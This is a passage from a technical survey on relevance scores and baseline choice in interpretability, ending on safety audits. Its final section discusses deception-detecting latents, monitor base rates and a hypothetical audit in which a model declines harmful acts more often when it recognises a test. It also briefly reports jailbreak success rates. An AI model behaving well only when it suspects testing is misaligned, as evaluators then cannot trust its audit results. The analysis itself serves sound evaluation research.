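The trick works for any two sets of inputs. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on CLIP embeddings to tell the images of one dataset from those of another. The classifier's log-odds rank images by how typical they are of one dataset versus the other. The method captions the ten most typical images of each dataset, and a language model describes how the captions differ.

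A second branch of LatentDiff uses a sparse autoencoder but no classifier. For each latent, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the activation distributions in the two datasets. If an image is equally likely to come from either dataset, this divergence equals the mutual information between the latent's activation and the image's dataset. LatentDiff then proposes the labels of the latents with the highest divergence as the differences between the datasets.

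As a test, Flora and colleagues built pairs of datasets, each pair around one kind of object. For example, both datasets show dogs, but only one includes dogs with surfboards, and only the other includes dogs with motorcycles. These distinguishing images make up 5% to 50% of a dataset. The score is the similarity in meaning between the true difference and the best of five proposals, where 1 is a perfect match. Proposals from the autoencoder averaged 0.548, those from the classifier averaged 0.615, and a mix of three from one and two from the other averaged 0.678. VisDiff, an older method that captions random images, scored 0.298 and took more than five times as long as the autoencoder branch.

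The mixture helps because the autoencoder has no latent for some concepts, while the classifier works without a list of concepts. Still, LatentDiff's first proposal was the right word in only 7.8% of cases, and its first five included the right word in 23.9%. The average similarity fell to 0.41 on more than a million images, with differences that affected as little as 1% of each half. Antidotes (B) appear in one document in 1,000, which is ten times rarer than 1%.

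### Contrastive estimates and their ceiling

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, turned the yes-or-no question into multiple choice. Applied to the chatbot, a network receives a document x and K replies, of which one is real and the others are random. It gives each reply a positive score f(x,y), and its probability that reply i is the real one is

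f(x,yᵢ) / Σ f(x,yⱼ)

The loss, called InfoNCE, is the average of −log of the probability that the network gives to the real reply. By Bayes' rule, the best possible probabilities have the same form, with the probability ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)) in place of f. Training therefore pushes f towards a multiple of that ratio. The loss also gives a lower bound:

mutual information ≥ log K − loss

The bound is log K minus the loss, where K is the number of candidate replies. A network that gives every candidate a probability of 1/K has a loss of log K, so the bound is zero. If the network gives the real reply a probability of 1, the loss is zero and the bound is log K. The loss can't be lower, because a probability can't exceed 1, so the estimate can't exceed log K however much information the texts share. With 64 candidates the ceiling is 6 bits, and each further bit requires twice as many candidates.

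The estimate falls short even below the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that if the true value is D bits, it can't exceed

D − log₂( 1 + (2ᴰ − 1)/K )

For a true value of 2 bits, this is 1.19 bits with four candidates, although log₂ 4 is 2, and 1.93 bits with 64.

The individual scores have another flaw. Multiplying all the scores for one document by 100 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training determines f only up to a factor that can differ between documents. The scores can be used to rank several replies to one document, but not to compare how closely different documents are tied to their replies. Ryu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by adding a "none of the replies is real" option with a fixed score, which forces the network to learn the ratio itself. This gave the most accurate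 estimates of mutual information in their tests, but the networks did no better on later tasks.

### Scoring replies in a conversation

Guo, Huang and Kong (2026), in *PMIScore*, fix the scale with a different loss. They use PMI to measure how well a reply engages with a conversation, on the grounds that "I know how you feel" fits almost any context and should score near zero. A language model turns each conversation and reply into a list of numbers, and a small network turns that list into a positive score D. Training maximises

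(average of ln D over real pairs) − (average of D over shuffled pairs)

A pair with probability p among the real pairs and q among the shuffled ones contributes p ln D − qD to the objective. This term is highest when D equals the ratio p/q, with no arbitrary constant factor.

To get data with a known PMI, Guo and colleagues combined 20 contexts and 20 replies with chosen probabilities and had a language model paraphrase them. When topics linked contexts to replies, scores from the largest of six language models correlated at 0.81 with the true PMI. Their mean squared error was 0.34, compared with 0.70 for InfoNCE. The smallest model had a correlation of 0.47 and a mean squared error of 1.29. When contexts and replies were independent, and the true PMI was therefore zero, the mean squared error was still about 0.25. This corresponds to a typical error of half a nat, or 0.7 bits, which is more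 than half of A's PMI.

On real English conversations, the best version ranked a true reply above a false one 95% of the time, the same rate as InfoNCE. Its correlation with human ratings of relevance was 0.47 in English and 0.58 in Chinese. An older method, which estimates the densities directly, agreed better with the English ratings for two of the six language models. Guo and colleagues had to cap the scores to keep outliers from distorting the training, and they say the choice of cap could be improved.

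Some of the false replies came from the same conversation as the true one. This makes the task harder, but the false pairs no longer follow p(x)p(y), so the score is not exactly a PMI. A reply that merely stays on topic will score lower than it would if the false replies were all random.

### Why no method can certify a large value

A loss without a built-in ceiling still can't guarantee that mutual information is large. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) study methods that compute a distribution-free lower bound from N samples, meaning one that is correct at least 99% of the time whatever the data look like. They prove that if N is at least 50, the bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%. For 10,000 documents, this limit is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits.

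A related result on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions p and q shows the idea most simply. Suppose a method knows p exactly and has N samples from q. Now replace q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. At least a quarter of the time, all N samples still come from q, and the method can't detect the change. But the mixture gives every value at least 1/N of its probability under p, so the true divergence is at most ln N. A method that is reliable for the mixture can therefore only rarely report more than ln N for q. As with antidotes and snake venom, the difficulty comes from rare events that a sample may miss.

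The proof for mutual information uses entropy. A sample of size N without repeats looks much the same whether the number of possible values is a modest multiple of N² or infinite, and the logarithm of N² gives the term 2 ln N.

This limit rules out a guarantee of 100 bits from any realistic dataset, which would take nearly 100 trillion samples. It doesn't affect the two-by-two tables, because a yes-or-no outcome never carries more than 1 bit. It also doesn't rule out guarantees that assume something about the data, such as a small number of possible values. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof of a published guarantee for MINE, a popular neural estimator.

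Estimates without a guarantee remain possible too. McAllester and Stratos train one model to predict x alone and another to predict x from y, then subtract the second model's loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, and a sample can measure it well, but the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound. They tested this on artificial data with a known answer, using 128 samples per training step:

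| True mutual information (nats) | Contrastive estimate | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

The contrastive estimate cannot exceed ln 128 = 4.85. McAllester and Stratos used the true value to choose every method's settings, but that value is unknown in practice. On real text, the difference-of-entropies estimate was 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences paired with their German translations. For shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Errors of this size are small relative to 120 bits but larger than A's PMI.

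### Information that a predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the quantity instead of the estimator. They start from a family of predictors, such as all linear probes or all networks of a certain design, and define

usable information = (lowest average loss without the input) − (lowest average loss with the input)

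The loss is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gives to the actual outcome, and each minimum is taken over the predictors in the family. Predictors must be able to ignore the input, which ensures that the result is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

With a smaller family of models, usable information can be zero or close to it even when mutual information is high. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with a sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although no processing can increase mutual information. Another example is the disease that Information Pursuit could miss, which is present when exactly one of two findings is present. A linear probe can use none of the information in those findings,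 but a network with one hidden layer can use all of it.

The same gap appears in trained networks. Van den Oord and colleagues tested two classifiers on the same speech representations. A linear classifier identified the speech sound in 64.6% of cases, and a classifier with one hidden layer did so in 72.5%.

Xu and colleagues also prove that an estimate of usable information becomes accurate as the sample size N grows, provided the family is not too flexible. The error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The result is consistent with McAllester and Stratos's limit because the estimate covers only what the family can predict.

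*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines a pointwise version for a single input x and outcome y:

pointwise usable information = log₂ g′(y|x) − log₂ g(y)

Here g′ is the family's best predictor with the input, and g is its best predictor without it. If g gives the advice a probability of 0.1 and g′ raises it to 0.25, the score is 1.32 bits, the same as A's PMI. If g′ lowers it to 0.05 for a document that did lead to the advice, the score is −1 bit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets a negative score as meaning that the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

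A low score can mean that the information is absent or that the predictors used can't extract it. If a linear probe finds no trace of deception in a model's activations, a larger probe still might. A high score can also mislead, because a powerful probe may extract a concept that the model never uses. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same family of predictors.

### Asking a language model for the ratio

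In *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech (2026) avoid training by asking a language model for the probabilities. They tested this on three datasets in which several people had responded to the same items. P(y|x) is the share of people who gave response y to item x, and P(y) is the share of y among responses to all items. In the word-association data, 94% of people responded to "shove" with "push", which makes up 0.05% of all responses, so the PMI is 10.9 bits. The other two datasets contain emotions that readers found in online comments, and judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

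PromptNCE lists the response among a few alternatives and has the model divide all the probability between them and an "other" option. Without that option, the model would have to divide it all among the listed responses, which would make its estimates of P(y|x) too high. The model estimates the base rate P(y) from a separate prompt that includes a few examples from the dataset. Subtracting log P(y) from log P(y|x) gives the PMI.

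The table shows rank correlations with the human values for 500 pairs per dataset, using the model Claude Sonnet 4:

| Estimate | Word associations | Emotions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(y given x), without "other" | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| P(y given x), with "other" | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| PMI, from a single direct question | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| PMI, from PromptNCE | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
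| PMI, from PromptNCE with the true base rates | 0.88 | 0.65 | about 0.78 |
| PMI, from the true base rates alone | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

The "other" option improved P(y|x) most for word associations, where a short list leaves out nearly all of the 10,469 responses. It made no difference for sentence pairs, where the list is complete. It hardly affected the final PMI. Simpler prompts with the same base-rate question did about equally well on the first two datasets.

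In the last row, ranking word-association pairs only by how rare the response is gives a correlation of 0.86 with human PMI, well above PromptNCE's 0.70. Adding the model's estimates of P(y|x) to the true base rates raises this to just 0.88, and for emotions it lowers the correlation from 0.77 to 0.65. A method can therefore agree well with human PMI while capturing little about which responses go with which items. The sentence pairs are a better test of this because their base rates have almost no effect on the ranking.

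Woodrow and Piech also tried the method in a setting where the true PMI is unknown. A teacher wrote summaries of what 100 programming students understood, and the score measured how well a summary distinguished its student's code from other students' code. The teacher's summary scored higher than a generic one in 88% of comparisons on the code it described, and in 73.5% on code the student wrote later. A generic summary is easy to outscore, though, and the study didn't test whether the score can separate a good summary from a mediocre one.

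Averaging repeated estimates does not remove the errors. Woodrow and Piech asked another model, GPT-5.2, to estimate P(y|x) ten times for each of 50 word pairs. The rankings from the ten runs had an average correlation of 0.86 with one another but only 0.43 with the human data, and averaging all ten runs raised the correlation with the human data to 0.44.

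## The choice of baseline distribution

Every relevance score is a comparison with a baseline, so changing the baseline changes the true value of the score. Small samples and false detections instead move the estimate away from that true value.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 documents in the running example are messages to a clinic. The chatbot advises seeing a doctor after 40% of these messages and after 6.7% of the other documents. Medicines (A) appear in 600 of the clinic messages and 1,400 of the other documents. In both groups, the chatbot gives this advice after 25% of the documents that contain a medicine.

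| Population | Base rate of the advice | Rate with a medicine | PMI (bits) | Weight of evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all documents | 10% | 25% | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| clinic messages | 40% | 25% | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| other documents | 6.7% | 25% | 1.91 | 2.22 |

The advice is more likely when a medicine is mentioned if we count all documents, but less likely if we count only clinic messages, perhaps because many patients who name a medicine only want a repeat prescription. None of these figures is the result of estimation error. The 95% interval for the PMI among clinic messages runs from about −0.9 to −0.5 bits, so collecting more messages would not raise it to the 1.32 bits found over all documents. A clinic that wants to use the chatbot needs the score of −0.68, while someone sorting a mixed batch of documents needs 1.32.

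The weight of evidence changes too. A change in the base rate alone would not affect it, but clinic messages also differ in how often medicines appear, both among documents with the advice and among those without it.

### An association that exists only in the mixture

Pooling two populations can create an association that neither has. Suppose 80% of the clinic messages and 10% of the other documents open with a greeting, and that within each group greetings are unrelated to the advice.

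| Population | Documents with a greeting | Of these, led to the advice | Base rate | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clinic messages | 800 | 320 (40%) | 40% | 0 |
| other documents | 900 | 60 (6.7%) | 6.7% | 0 |
| all documents | 1,700 | 380 (22.4%) | 10% | 1.16 |

Over all documents, greetings score almost as high as medicines. A greeting helps with prediction when a document's source is unknown, because it suggests that the document came from the clinic. But adding a greeting to a news article wouldn't necessarily make the chatbot more likely to give the advice. With 1,700 documents, the association would be significant under any reasonable test.

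The remedy is to compute the score separately for each source, which requires knowing the sources. The pairing of software with questions and answers that Jiang and colleagues reported in the Pile arose similarly, from the dataset's mix of websites.

### Three things called a baseline

Researchers use "baseline" for at least three separate choices:

- the population that supplies the base rate, such as all documents or only clinic messages
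- the dataset that defines the concept, such as the labelled examples from which a detector learns to recognise medicines
- the stand-in for an absent concept, such as a blank or another word in place of a medicine's name

A researcher could train a medicine detector on hospital records, use it to count medicines in news articles, and replace each medicine's name with "product" to see whether a chatbot's replies change. If the researcher reports only one of these three choices, readers can't tell what the other two were. Some methods also have their own baseline. CLIP-Dissect, for example, compares a neuron with the rest of its layer.

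### The dataset that defines the concept

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied three explanation methods to the same network using two different sets of labelled images, and compared the results. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. The image sets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103, both part of Broden, the collection made for labelling neurons.

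The simplest method predicts the network's output from a weighted sum of the concepts that people marked in each image. For hockey arenas, the concepts with the largest weights were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For corn fields, they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

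The second method, NetDissect, labels a neuron with the concept whose marked areas overlap most with the areas that activate the neuron, measured by IoU. There were 123 neurons that passed the method's cut-off of 0.04 with both datasets. Of these, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets, or 69 by the count in the paper's appendix. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 passed the cut-off for both labels, so most of these neurons don't simply respond to two concepts. However, many labels were weak matches. The "pool table" label had an IoU of 0.07 and the "horse" label 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match. A small change in the data can easily change which weak match ranks first.

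The third method, TCAV, represents a concept as a direction in activation space, found by training a linear classifier to separate images with the concept from images without it. For 32 concepts, the directions from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The classifiers worked well on both datasets, but two good classifiers can have different directions if the activations contain many cues to the same concept. Comparing directions from two halves of one dataset would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

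Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets do. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, so the highest possible PMI for "dog" is 3.1 bits in Pascal and 7.6 bits in ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

They also tested how well each dataset represents what the network learned, by retraining the network's last layer on that dataset's images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained network matched the original on 75.7% of ADE20k's images and 63.7% of Pascal's. The figure was 89.3% for a bird classifier tested on images like those it was trained on. They recommend choosing a dataset similar to the model's training data, but acknowledge that few datasets have the necessary labels. They tested each method on only one model.

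A dataset also limits which concepts an explanation can use. A fourth method explained "bathroom" with toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. All five were harder to learn than "bathroom", so the network probably does not recognise bathrooms by first detecting these objects.

#### Later findings

*CoProNN* (2024) confirms that different datasets can give very different explanations. It found that Broden's pictures for "striped" showed animals such as tigers and fish, while those for "dotted" and "chequered" showed clothing and materials or came from drawing software. A detector trained on the "dotted" pictures could partly be detecting cloth instead of dots.

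Similar problems occur in language models. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron seems to respond to one kind of input in one dataset and to a different kind in another. The training data of a sparse autoencoder also influences which latents exist. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites findings that autoencoders trained on text unlike the model's own training data often learn quirks of that text, so it trains them on text the model generated.

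Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a score from a probing dataset can be from its true value. For AUROC, a common measure of how well activations separate inputs with a concept from those without it, the error bound is proportional to

1 / √( N ρ (1 − ρ) )

where N is the number of inputs and ρ is the prevalence of the concept. A concept found in one input in 1,000 therefore needs about 90 times as many inputs as one found in one in ten for the same bound. Yan and colleagues also resample the dataset many times and label the neuron each time, which produces a set of plausible labels instead of a single one.

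These guarantees assume that the probing inputs are a random sample from the population of interest. A neuron could be labelled "horse" in every resample of Pascal and still be labelled "pool table" when probed with ADE20k, so resampling one dataset can't replace testing on a second one.

### Stand-ins for an absent feature

To measure how much a single prediction depends on a feature, a researcher needs to know what the model would have predicted without it. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed three ways to find out. Some classifiers, though not many, accept a feature marked as unknown. Retraining the classifier without the feature is another option, but it is impractical for a large network and thousands of pixels. The third is to average over the values that the feature could have had:

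P(y|rest) = Σ P(v|rest) P(y|rest, v)

Here y is the predicted class, v runs over the possible values of the feature, and "rest" is everything else in the input. Prediction difference analysis, as Zintgraf and colleagues apply it to images, works as follows:

1. Select a patch of the image, typically 10 by 10 pixels.
2. Draw ten replacements for the patch.
3. Run the classifier on each altered image and average the ten probabilities of the class.
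4. Subtract the log-odds of that average from the log-odds for the original image. The difference is the weight of evidence of the patch.
5. Repeat this for every position of the patch, and give each pixel the average score of all the patches that contained it.

The second step depends on the baseline. Marginal sampling ignores the pixels around the patch and takes the replacement from the same position in another image, so it uses P(v) in place of P(v|rest). Conditional sampling draws a replacement that fits the surrounding pixels, using a normal distribution over slightly larger patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

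With conditional sampling, a patch gets a high score only if it affects the prediction and is hard to predict from its surroundings. In a picture of a saxophone, marginal sampling gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, while conditional sampling concentrated the high scores more on the object. Zintgraf and colleagues preferred conditional sampling because its results looked more specific, but they did not test which version describes the classifier more accurately.

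#### What each kind of sampling measures

In the running example, every document that mentions a dose also mentions a medicine. A dose-only classifier gives the advice a probability of 30.8% if a document mentions a dose and 6.9% otherwise. A dose-and-medicine classifier gives 30.8% if a document mentions both and 6.9% otherwise. The two classifiers therefore make the same prediction for all 10,000 documents.

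A researcher replaces the medicine in a document that mentions both a medicine and a dose. Conditional sampling always inserts another medicine, because a dose never occurs without one. Neither classifier's prediction changes, so the medicine scores 0 bits for both.

Marginal sampling inserts a medicine only 20% of the time, because that is how often medicines occur. The dose-only classifier's prediction still does not change, so the medicine scores 0. The other classifier's average probability drops to 11.7%, and the medicine scores 1.75 bits.

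Conditional sampling measures what the medicine adds to the information in the rest of the document, while marginal sampling measures how far the classifier's output depends on the medicine when everything else stays fixed. Marginal sampling can distinguish the two classifiers only by using documents that mention a dose but no medicine, which never occur in the data.

The other possible classes form a baseline too. For a picture of an elephant, the classifier's three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. Zintgraf and colleagues found that similar parts of the picture supported all three when they scored each class separately. When they used the final probabilities, where a higher probability for one class means lower probabilities for the others, the ears distinguished the three classes.

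### The dispute over Shapley values

The same choice divides users of Shapley values, which share out a prediction among its features. The method adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. At each step, it needs a prediction based on only some of the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three ways to fill in the missing ones:

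- An interventional baseline draws them from a reference population, regardless of the known features.
- An observational baseline, also called conditional, draws them from inputs that share the known features.
- A single-reference baseline copies them from one fixed input, such as a row of zeros.

The interventional and observational baselines correspond to marginal and conditional sampling. They always agree only if the features are independent. For a document that mentions a medicine and a dose, both classifiers raise the probability of the advice from an average of 10% to 30.8%. The Shapley values divide this increase of 20.8 percentage points as follows:

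| Classifier | Baseline | Medicine (points) | Dose (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dose-only | interventional | 0 | 20.8 |
| dose-and-medicine | interventional | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| either | observational | 6.2 | 14.6 |

Dominik Janzing and colleagues argued for the interventional baseline in 2020, on the grounds that an explanation of a model should give no credit to a feature the model ignores. The observational baseline gives medicines 6.2 points even for the dose-only classifier, because a document that mentions a medicine is more likely to mention a dose. If the feature were a patient's ethnicity, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the classifier uses it.

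Supporters of the observational baseline object that the interventional one gives the model inputs that can't occur. The 9.5 points for medicines depend entirely on how the classifier treats a dose without a medicine. A network may behave erratically on such inputs because it wasn't trained on any, and a dishonest developer could design it to behave differently on them to mislead an auditor. The two classifiers are indistinguishable in normal use, and the observational baseline gives them the same explanation.

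The observational baseline is also harder to compute, because it needs a distribution of the missing features for every combination of known ones. *RelShap* (2026) lists several approximations, including a multivariate normal distribution and the empirical distribution among training examples. A poor approximation could again produce unrealistic inputs.

The interventional baseline is better for finding out which features a model uses in its calculation, and the observational baseline is better for finding out what one can infer about the prediction from a feature. Neither shows what would happen if someone changed the feature in the real world. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

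#### Choosing the reference inputs

Two researchers who both use an interventional baseline can still get different answers if their reference populations differ. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the reference population as part of the quantity that a Shapley value estimates. Some software summarises the population with a few typical inputs to save time. This changes the quantity being estimated, so running the software for longer doesn't remove the difference.

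A single reference input is even harder to choose. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result. Zero isn't a neutral value for income, for example, because it means that a person earned nothing, not that their income is unknown.

The choice of baseline doesn't always affect how well an explanation performs. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) compared a zero baseline with a mean baseline on two physics problems and found little difference in how faithful the explanations were to the model. But it scored each baseline against its own reference, so the two sets of explanations could be equally faithful and still differ from each other.

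### Replacing words in a prompt

Even replacing a word with a blank changes the grammar of a sentence. In *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) compare three stand-ins for omitted words in ConceptX, a method based on Shapley values that scores the content words of a prompt, which they call concepts. ConceptX leaves out different combinations of words and measures how similar the model's new response is to the original. A word's score is the average similarity when the word is present minus the average when it is absent.

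One version deletes the absent words. Another replaces them with neutral words chosen by the language model GPT-4o mini, such as "group" for "team". The third replaces them with antonyms from a database, or with a random word if the database has none.

Neutral replacement words were hard to find. In the paper's examples, the neutral replacement for "hide" is "display", which means nearly the opposite and could exaggerate the importance of "hide". The one for "remain" is "stay", which means the same and could conceal the importance of "remain".

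To test the method, Amara and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring word from sentences in film reviews and measured how much a separate classifier's probability for the sentence's sentiment changed. A larger change suggests that the method found a more important word.

| Model being explained | Deletion | Neutral word | Antonym | Word picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.281 | 0.252 | 0.297 | 0.132 |
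| Mistral-7B | 0.247 | 0.253 | 0.232 | 0.133 |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.174 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.291 | 0.259 | 0.246 | 0.133 |

The choice of stand-in made only a modest difference in this test. No stand-in was best for all four models, and the gap between the best and the worst was at most 0.045. But the three versions could have similar averages and still pick different words, which would matter to a user reading the explanation of a single prompt.

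The choice of stand-in made a similar difference on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from Mistral-7B. Without a defence, 46.3% of these attacks succeeded. Deleting the highest-scoring word reduced this to 24.2% when ConceptX computed the scores by deleting words, and to 28.1% when it computed them by substituting neutral words.

### Comparing declined applicants with accepted ones

Credit scoring shows how much the reference population can matter for individual cases. When a bank in the United States declines an application, the applicant is entitled to specific reasons, which can mix up two different questions. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) separates how much a characteristic reveals about default risk from why this applicant scored worse than accepted applicants.

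For the question about risk, they define the conditional weight of evidence:

conditional weight of evidence = log-odds of default given the full record − log-odds of default given the record without the characteristic

Suppose 10% of applicants with the same remaining record default, and learning an applicant's credit card use raises the risk to 20%. The odds grow by a factor of 2.25, which raises the log-odds by 1.17 bits, or 0.81 in the natural logarithms the study uses. The baseline of people with the same remaining record is the observational choice, and it doesn't treat unknown card use as zero.

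#### Three estimators

Sudjianto and Burakov tested three estimators on simulated credit records, for which they could compute the true values:

- The direct estimator trains one model on the full record and another without the characteristic, then subtracts their log-odds.
- The projection estimator replaces the second model with one that learns to predict the first model's probabilities from the remaining characteristics.
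- The leaf-local estimator counts how common the applicant's category is among defaulters and non-defaulters with similar remaining records.

The table shows the typical error of the first two, in natural logarithms. An estimator that always returned zero would have an error about equal to the spread of the true values.

| Characteristic | Spread of the true values | Direct | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
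| revolving credit, such as cards | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| late payments | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| age of the credit file | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| recent credit applications | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| instalment debt | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| public record, such as a court judgment | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Projection was more accurate than the direct estimator for every characteristic, but it inherits the full model's errors, and that model was very accurate in this simulation. For instalment debt, the direct estimator was worse than always estimating zero, and projection was barely better. The leaf-local estimator has a slightly different target because it sorts applicants into broad categories. It was much more accurate than the ordinary weight of evidence for most characteristics, but for instalment debt it was also worse than always estimating zero.

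Sudjianto and Burakov designed their simulation so that a young credit file lowers the risk for people who use much of their credit and raises it for people who use little. The ordinary weight of evidence for file age had the right sign in only 28% of the cases with a sizeable effect, because an average over the whole population hides this reversal. Similarly, the score for all documents hides the negative score for medicines among clinic messages.

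#### Changing the reference group

To explain a decline, Sudjianto and Burakov used Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the scores of 50 applicants from a group that had only just passed. They picked the 50 from that group either at random or by similarity to the declined applicant. Switching between these two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of the declined applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of reference applicants mattered far more than the model's errors.

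One applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available revolving credit:

| Reference group | Average use of revolving credit | Share with late payments | Contribution of late payments | Contribution of revolving credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 53% | 54% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| similar | 27% | 100% | 0.61 | 1.14 |

Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so late payments explained less of the gap, and credit use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was especially large. The leading reason changed for almost a third of the applicants, but most of these changes don't show in the totals. Late payments were the leading reason for 57% of declines under the random policy and 51% under the similar one.

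US rules mention comparing an applicant with those who only just passed or with all applicants, but don't settle which group to use. The group that only just passed is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what separated them from people in much the same position. However, this comparison can make a serious problem seem minor if everyone in the group shares it.

#### When the population has already been filtered

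A lender usually learns whether people repay only if it gave them credit. In the simulation, an earlier policy had accepted 69% of applicants, and 3.3% of those accepted defaulted, compared with 8.7% of all applicants. Among applicants whom the current model declines, using only the accepted population raised the conditional weight of evidence by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for late payments. The earlier policy had removed many riskier people from the comparison, so the same record looked worse. Characteristics the policy had not used were unaffected.

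Chat logs that have passed through a content filter could distort a relevance score in the same way if the filter removes texts that contain the concept.

### Choosing, stating and varying a baseline

The question should determine the baseline:

| Question | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| How likely is the outcome after such inputs in actual use? | inputs from the place where people will use the model |
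| Is the concept relevant beyond the general subject? | inputs on the same subject without the concept |
| Does the model's calculation use the concept? | the same input with the concept replaced and everything else fixed |
| What does the concept add to the rest of the input? | inputs that share everything except the concept |

The advice to use a dataset similar to the training data suits questions about what a model has learned. If a clinic uses a chatbot trained on general text, the clinic's own messages are a better guide to how the chatbot will behave there.

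*OperatorSHAP* recommends always reporting the baseline with the explanation, and Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting such choices. For a score based on counts, it is most useful to add the two-by-two table for each source, so that readers can compute the score against another baseline. "Medicines score 1.32 bits" is much less informative than "the chatbot gave the advice after 25% of documents with a medicine, 10% of all documents and 40% of clinic messages". If the method replaces concepts, readers also need the replacement rule and some examples, because they can easily spot a replacement such as "display" for "hide" in a list.

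A researcher can test how much a result depends on the baseline by repeating the analysis with a different population, labelled dataset or stand-in, changing one at a time. But picking the most striking result after trying many baselines creates the same selection problem as searching many concepts. It is safer to choose the main baseline in advance and report the results for all the others.

If the outcome's rate with the concept stays the same, PMI can be checked against other base rates without new data. Its sign changes when the base rate reaches the outcome's rate with the concept, which is 25% for medicines and 80% for antidotes (B).

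## Safety claims that rest on relevance scores

Safety claims about language models often depend on a relevance score, even when nobody has computed one. For example, an auditor sees that a latent labelled "deception" was active and concludes that the model was deceiving someone. A developer argues that a model behaved well because it suspected a test. A researcher blames a bad habit on a concept in the training data, as with Tulu-3's stock phrase about correct answers.

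The concepts in these claims tend to be rare in ordinary use but common in test sets, because testers deliberately include them. Suppose deception occurs in one ordinary transcript in 1,000, but in half of the transcripts in a test set that tempts the model to deceive. A latent is active on 90% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. Of the transcripts that activate it, 99% are deceptive in the test set but only 8% are in ordinary use, where honest transcripts are so common that they produce most of the activations. An auditor who checks the latent on the test set will therefore trust it far too much when using it to monitor ordinary conversations.

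### One audit, two baselines

In a hypothetical audit, a model has the chance to do something harmful in each of 1,000 test transcripts and declines in 800 of them. A detector finds the concept "being tested" in 60% of the transcripts where the model declines, in 55% of all test transcripts and in 2% of transcripts from ordinary use. The 60% rate is 1.09 times the rate in all test transcripts (0.13 bits) and 30 times the rate in ordinary use (4.9 bits). An auditor using the first comparison could report that the concept hardly matters, while one using the second could report that it is 30 times as common when the model declines.

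The ratio of 30 takes its numerator from tests and its denominator from ordinary use. Within the test set, the model declines in 80% of transcripts, so the ratio can't exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25. The 30 is the product of 1.09 and 27.5, and 27.5 is 55% divided by 2%. Nearly all of the 4.9 bits therefore measure how easily the model recognises the tests, regardless of what it does afterwards.

The ratio of 1.09 misleads in the other direction, because it has so little room to rise. The counts are easier to interpret:

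| "Being tested" | Declined | Did the harmful act | Total | Rate of harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | 480 | 70 | 550 | 12.7% |
| absent | 320 | 130 | 450 | 28.9% |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

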